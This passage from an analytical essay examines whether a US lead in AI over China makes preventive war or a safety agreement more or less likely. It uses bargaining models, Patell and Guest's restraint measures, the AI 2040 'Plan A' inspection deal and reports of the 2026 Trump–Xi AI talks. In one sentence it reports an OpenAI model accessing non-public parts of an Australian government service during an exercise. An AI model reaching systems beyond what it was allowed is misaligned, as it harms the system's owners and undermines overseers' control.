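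Chip factories are much more like jet engines. They depend on extreme precision, thousands of suppliers and long experience, and the factory in Yerevan showed that even complete equipment and instructions may not be enough. So an American lead in chips could last for many years while the lead in models stays at a few months. Horowitz expected something like this in 2018, when he wrote that algorithms spread easily once created, but the computing hardware needed to create them could keep others out.

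He also thought that finished algorithms would need little computing power to run, so the barrier would mostly disappear after training. That was true of the narrow systems he was writing about, but a follower that copied one of today's best models would still need many advanced chips to run it.

AI has far more civilian customers than stealth ever did, which, by Horowitz's argument, is another reason to expect it to spread quickly. It is harder to predict whether armed forces will reorganise to use it well. The US military may be reluctant to replace crewed aircraft and ships with large numbers of cheap drones, and a country with less invested in the old equipment could overtake it even with slightly worse AI.

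### How much five cases can prove

Five examples are enough to refute a claim that something always happens. The American lead in stealth shows that a rival does not always catch up within a few years, and MIRVs show that a leader does not always use its lead for restraint. They are too few to tell how likely anything is. If a lead had a 30% chance of provoking an attack each time, the chance of seeing none in five independent cases would be

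0.7⁵ ≈ 17%

so the absence of attacks is weak evidence that an attack on an AI leader is unlikely. The real evidence is weaker still, because the cases aren't independent. The Soviet Union was the follower in three of them and the United States was the leader, or one of the leaders, in four. They are also famous cases, and choosing different ones could change the pattern.

Few of these leads threatened to give one country permanent power over the others. Germany could live with a smaller fleet, and the Soviet Union could live with worse computers because it had nuclear weapons. A government that thought a rival's superintelligence would make it helpless would have more reason than either to resist falling behind.

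Researchers have studied related questions using larger sets of cases. The political scientist Graham Allison counted 16 rivalries over 500 years in which a rising power challenged the leading one, and 12 ended in war. These cases involved shifts in overall power rather than leads in a particular technology, and other scholars dispute his choice of cases. Statistical studies of war often use the Correlates of War project's index of national power, which combines population, steel production, energy use, soldiers and military spending but doesn't measure how advanced a country's weapons are.

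The closest evidence on the fear of preventive attack comes from a 2010 study by Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps of attacks on nuclear programmes between 1941 and 2000. They found that governments were more likely to attack a programme, or consider attacking it, if they had fought its owner before, if the two countries' foreign policies were far apart, or if the owner was a harsh autocracy. All the targets were countries without nuclear weapons, so the study cannot show how often one nuclear power would risk attacking another.

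## Whether a lead helps or hinders an agreement

A leading country that fears sabotage, or that can't finish its safety work before its rival catches up, could seek an agreement with that rival. People disagree about whether being ahead makes such an agreement easier to reach.

Anthropic holds that talks with China on AI safety are most likely to succeed when the United States has a large advantage in capability. It also considers a lead necessary for "favorable terms" with authoritarian states. The talks it describes are exchanges with Chinese experts about shared risks, which would require much less of either country than a treaty limiting AI development.

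The AI Futures Project thinks that a country falling behind has more reason to want a deal, and that the leader has the least reason to offer one. The project wants a deal that lets other countries catch up. Others say that no government will sign an agreement that requires it to stay behind.

### What a lead does to the bargain

A simple model shows how far each of these views holds. Suppose Arden is ahead of Belmark and would win a race with probability p. The winner gets all the benefits of AI, worth 1, unless its AI causes a disaster, which leaves both countries with nothing. The chance of disaster is r in a race and d under an agreement. Each country will sign only if its share of the benefits is worth at least what it expects from racing:

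Arden's minimum share = p × (1 − r) / (1 − d)

Belmark's minimum share = (1 − p) × (1 − r) / (1 − d)

Whatever remains after both minimums is the room for a deal. With d at 10%:

| Arden's chance of winning | Chance of disaster in a race | Arden's minimum | Belmark's minimum | Room for a deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30% | 39% | 39% | 22% |
| 90% | 30% | 70% | 8% | 22% |
| 90% | 15% | 85% | 9% | 6% |
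| 90% | 75% | 25% | 3% | 72% |

Arden's lead differs greatly between the first two rows, but the room for a deal is the same. The lead gets Arden better terms, as Anthropic expects, but doesn't make an agreement any more likely.

The AI Futures Project is right about equal terms. In the second row, an even split would raise Belmark's expected benefit from 0.07 to 0.45 and cut Arden's from 0.63 to 0.45, so Arden would refuse a deal that Belmark was eager to make. At a 30% risk of disaster, Arden would accept an even split only if it thought its chance of winning was below about 64%.

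Belmark might still agree to stay behind, because a guaranteed 20% would be worth more than twice what it expects from racing. It would demand more if it could also sabotage Arden. But the commitment problem arises again, since Arden could break its promise. If that would leave Belmark with nothing, it should accept 20% only if it thinks Arden is at least 39% likely to keep its word.

The third row shows a tension between making a lead safer and reaching a treaty. If Arden's lead lets it cut the danger of racing from 30% to 15%, an agreement would add less safety, and the room for a deal shrinks to 6%.

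A lead that is clear to both sides can help in a way the table leaves out, by making governments less likely to disagree about who would win. Such disagreements are common and can prevent a deal. If Arden puts its own chance of winning at 90% and Belmark puts its own at 40%, their minimums add up to 101% and no deal is possible.

### How a leader could make its promise believable

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest ask how the United States could convince other countries that it would not use very powerful AI to destroy them. They call such destruction "trampling". They want to remove the motive for preventive war, which is a narrower aim than an agreement on safety. The United States could take most of their proposed measures alone.

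They see two obstacles. A penalty that looks large today may be trivial to a country that AI has made vastly richer and stronger. A government's intentions can also change, because new people take office or because those already in office find that domination has become easy.

Because of these obstacles, many of the usual ways of showing good faith don't work. Suppose trampling Belmark would be worth 100 to an aggressive Arden and nothing to a restrained one. If Arden spends 10 today to prove its goodwill, it can't recover that money by behaving well later, so an aggressive Arden would still gain 100 by trampling Belmark. It would therefore be willing to pay the 10 to be left alone until it was ready. Regular future payments have the same flaw if Arden owes them whether or not it tramples Belmark.

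A penalty works better if it falls only on a country that breaks its promise, but it has to be greater than 100. Breaking a public pledge damages a country's reputation, but Patell and Guest doubt that this penalty would be large enough. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an enemy, and other countries would have little influence over a state that no longer needed them.

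One option is for the leading country to put something valuable within another country's reach. The United States, for example, could keep many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely. If it attacked a rival, the host could seize or destroy them. But nobody knows how many chips would be enough to deter an attack, and a country able to overpower its rivals might also be able to take its chips back by force. It would at least have to strike the host and its rivals at the same time.

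Weapons could also contain locks that prevent their use in a first strike, or an American attack could automatically shut down American data centres. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran was loosely similar, in that UN sanctions returned unless the Security Council voted to stop them. But either side might try to fool the sensors, and Belmark would need to know that Arden had no weapons without locks.

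Patell and Guest also list steps that the United States could begin sooner:

| Step | How it might reassure a rival | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Regular diplomacy | Repeated contact gives evidence that American aims haven't changed | Promises cost nothing to make |
| Training AI models to respect other countries' sovereignty | The models might refuse to help with an attack | Training sometimes fails, and anyone with the weights can cheaply undo it |
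| Giving Congress more control over first strikes | A president would pay a higher political price for attacking | One earlier bill covered only fighting expected to last more than a week, and an AI attack could be over sooner |
| More oversight of secret weapons programmes | Fewer people could hide or misuse a new weapon | New rules might suggest that such weapons are on the way |
| Chips that block dangerous abilities | American AI could not design certain weapons | The technology may take several years, and harmless-looking research can still lead to weapons |

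None of these would satisfy a rival that was sure the United States wanted to trample it and would soon be all-powerful. Patell and Guest think real governments will be much less certain, and so easier to reassure. Suppose a preventive war would be a fifth as bad for Belmark as being trampled. Belmark then attacks only if it thinks the chance of being trampled is above 20%. If it is sure that Arden will gain the power to trample it, Arden has to persuade it that the chance of abuse is no more than 20%. If Belmark thinks Arden has only a 25% chance of ever gaining that power, it holds off even if it thinks Arden would be 80% likely to abuse it (0.25 × 0.8 = 20%).

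The leader also has to reassure its rival only until the rival catches up. This promise is easier to make if the leader expects to be ahead for a year or two than if its lead keeps growing.

### The deal in AI 2040

The AI Futures Project would rather give up the lead. AI 2040's *Plan A* describes a deal that the United States and China make in 2029, after which the world holds off superintelligence until 2040. Its authors present the deal as a recommendation and don't expect governments to adopt it. The main steps are:

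1. Countries declare their AI chips and put nearly all of them in places that the other side can inspect.
2. The world stops training new models while governments negotiate, but goes on using the models it has.
3. Training resumes at a slower pace. Companies publish their algorithms and research results and let outsiders examine their models, though they do not release the weights for anyone to download.
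4. Each side keeps its chips where the other can disable them if the deal fails.

Inspectors would also work in the chip factories and follow new chips to the declared sites. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the United States could then be confident that it was able to inspect at least 98.5% of China's chips. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* explains that, in the last step, nearly all American data centres would move to Mongolia, and their chips would run only while China kept sending encrypted messages that let them continue. Chinese data centres would move to Canada. This arrangement is called "mutually assured compute destruction". It resembles MAIM, except that both countries agree in advance to be vulnerable.

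The authors think this would be more stable than a lead because a secret breakthrough could no longer put anyone far ahead. The earlier equation for how a lead changes gives a rough idea of the effect. With chips gaining the leader six months a year and a copying rate of 1, the lead settled at six months. If open research raised the copying rate to 12, it would settle at

6 ÷ 12 = half a month

A country so close behind has little reason to fear domination, and the leader would gain little by speeding up. With dozens of companies near the frontier, more people could also notice and understand a dangerous experiment. The agreed pace would provide the extra time for safety without anyone needing a lead.

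Output would still roughly double every year during the slowdown, according to Rodriguez and Cox's introduction to an interview with co-author Daniel Kokotajlo. That is an extraordinary forecast, and the plan would be harder to win support for if growth turned out to be normal.

### Objections to the deal

The 1.5% of chips that inspectors might miss could matter more than it sounds. If research speed grows with the square root of compute, a secret project with 1.5% of a country's chips would work at

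√0.015 ≈ 12%

of the speed it could reach with all of them. In ten years it would make more than a year of full-speed progress, and it could read everybody else's research. If the public projects were moving at less than 12% of full speed, the secret one would overtake them. The square-root rule comes from comparing much more similar laboratories, so it may be badly wrong here, and a secret project would also be hard to hide for years. But the risk grows with the length of the pause, as hardlyworking1, in *Executive summary*, notes. The AI 2040 team admits in *additional research for plan a* that its members had different intuitions about secret projects and remain quite uncertain. Counting chips would also miss anyone who found a way to build superintelligence with very few of them.

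Forethought raises a different problem, which it calls dry tinder. While the deal holds back AI research, chips pile up. If the deal then collapses, the chips could fuel a much faster intelligence explosion than the world would have had without any deal. Let N be the risk of catastrophe with no deal, L the risk if the deal lasts, and K the risk if it collapses. The deal reduces the overall risk only if its chance of collapse is below

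(N − L) / (K − L)

Suppose L is 5%. If N is 10% and K is 50%, the deal is worth trying only if its chance of collapse is less than 11%. If N is 75% and K is 90%, it is worth trying even with an 82% chance of collapse. This is why people who expect a catastrophe find the plan much more attractive than people who don't.

*AI 2040* proposes dealing with the dry tinder by destroying compute, since chips that no longer run can't feed an explosion. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, replies that data centres which are easy to destroy may tempt countries to seize them, sabotage them or strike first during a false alarm. Nuclear deterrence relies on weapons that can survive an attack, whereas these data centres are meant not to survive one. As under MAIM, neither side would have a clear signal for when to act. A country whose economy depended less on AI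 could also gain an advantage by shutting down everyone's chips.

This is probably the weakest part of the plan. The "continue" messages help a little, because a country that stops sending them can start again, and a temporary shutdown is a smaller mistake than a bombing. But the plan doesn't set out how governments would settle disputes before reaching that point. It leaves this open on purpose and welcomes a better structure. It argues that a deal in which countries can at least see each other's research is still safer than a secret race.

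China would get American research for free and protection from American dominance, while the United States would give up its lead. In the bargaining model, Arden refuses an even split when the risk of disaster is 30%, but accepts as little as 25% of the benefits when the risk is 75%. So Washington would have to share much of the authors' alarm about that risk before it made this offer.

China might also see little benefit in an agreement. If Beijing expects to catch up anyway, or doesn't believe a gap of a few months could be fatal, it has less reason to let American inspectors into its data centres. The AI Futures Project accepts this, but points out that if China did catch up, the United States would have more reason to want a deal. An agreement on equal terms may therefore be easiest to reach when neither side is confident of winning, which is what supporters of a clear lead want to avoid.

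### What the United States and China agreed in 2026

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times between May and November 2026. In Washington in September, they set up regular talks on AI and a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are almost identical except that the White House calls the talks a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and China calls them an "AI Dialogue". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the White House had said the two leaders agreed on the new term.

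The incident channel could make a lead less dangerous. OpenAI has disclosed that one of its models got into non-public parts of an Australian government statistics service during an internal exercise in June. If an American model did the same to a Chinese ministry, Beijing might think it was under attack, and a quick warning could prevent retaliation. But the governments have not said publicly who would staff the channel, which incidents they would report or what should happen after a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The next round of talks was due in November, and by the 17th neither side had announced a date.

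Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. This extends a 2024 understanding between President Biden and Xi that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) describes a broader result, but Bessent's account is more specific.

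Prime Minister Andy Burnham plans to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, which includes both the United States and China, to seek wider AI rules through a "Manchester Compact". It would call for incident reports, independent safety checks and the ability for people to intervene in what AI does, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026). These measures could make the leading companies more careful, but they would not by themselves slow anyone down or narrow the gap between countries. The leading country is also reluctant, as Trump was already rejecting global AI rules when Burnham began pressing for them in September (Stan, *'Rise to this moment'*, 2026).

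### Whether the American lead moved either side

The two presidents' positions in Shenzhen look much like what the AI Futures Project would predict. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety. Bessent said American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips.

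But other explanations fit equally well. Naharnet's *China, US to open AI 'communication channel' after summit* (2026) notes that Trump has repeatedly dismissed the idea that AI could threaten humanity. He might therefore oppose such rules even if the United States were behind. Xi has promoted international AI governance since at least October 2023, and calling for safety is an easy way for China to look responsible.

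The agreements are weak evidence about the effect of a lead, because neither country had to give up any progress to make them. A hotline is useful to both sides whether the gap is one month or twenty. Bessent said that the military accord had "nothing to do with competition". An American offer to limit American laboratories, or a Chinese offer to accept inspections in return for chips, would be better evidence.

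The United States could try to trade its advantage in chips for safety measures, but the chips it has been willing to sell don't give it much leverage. Bessent said that China had placed few orders for Nvidia's H200, the most advanced chip it could buy under licence, because it was trying to develop its own chips. Chinese companies would value rented access to better chips more, as Moonshot's reliance on foreign data centres shows. Washington has just restricted that access and could offer to restore some of it in exchange for inspections or safety tests, but this would shorten the American lead. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.
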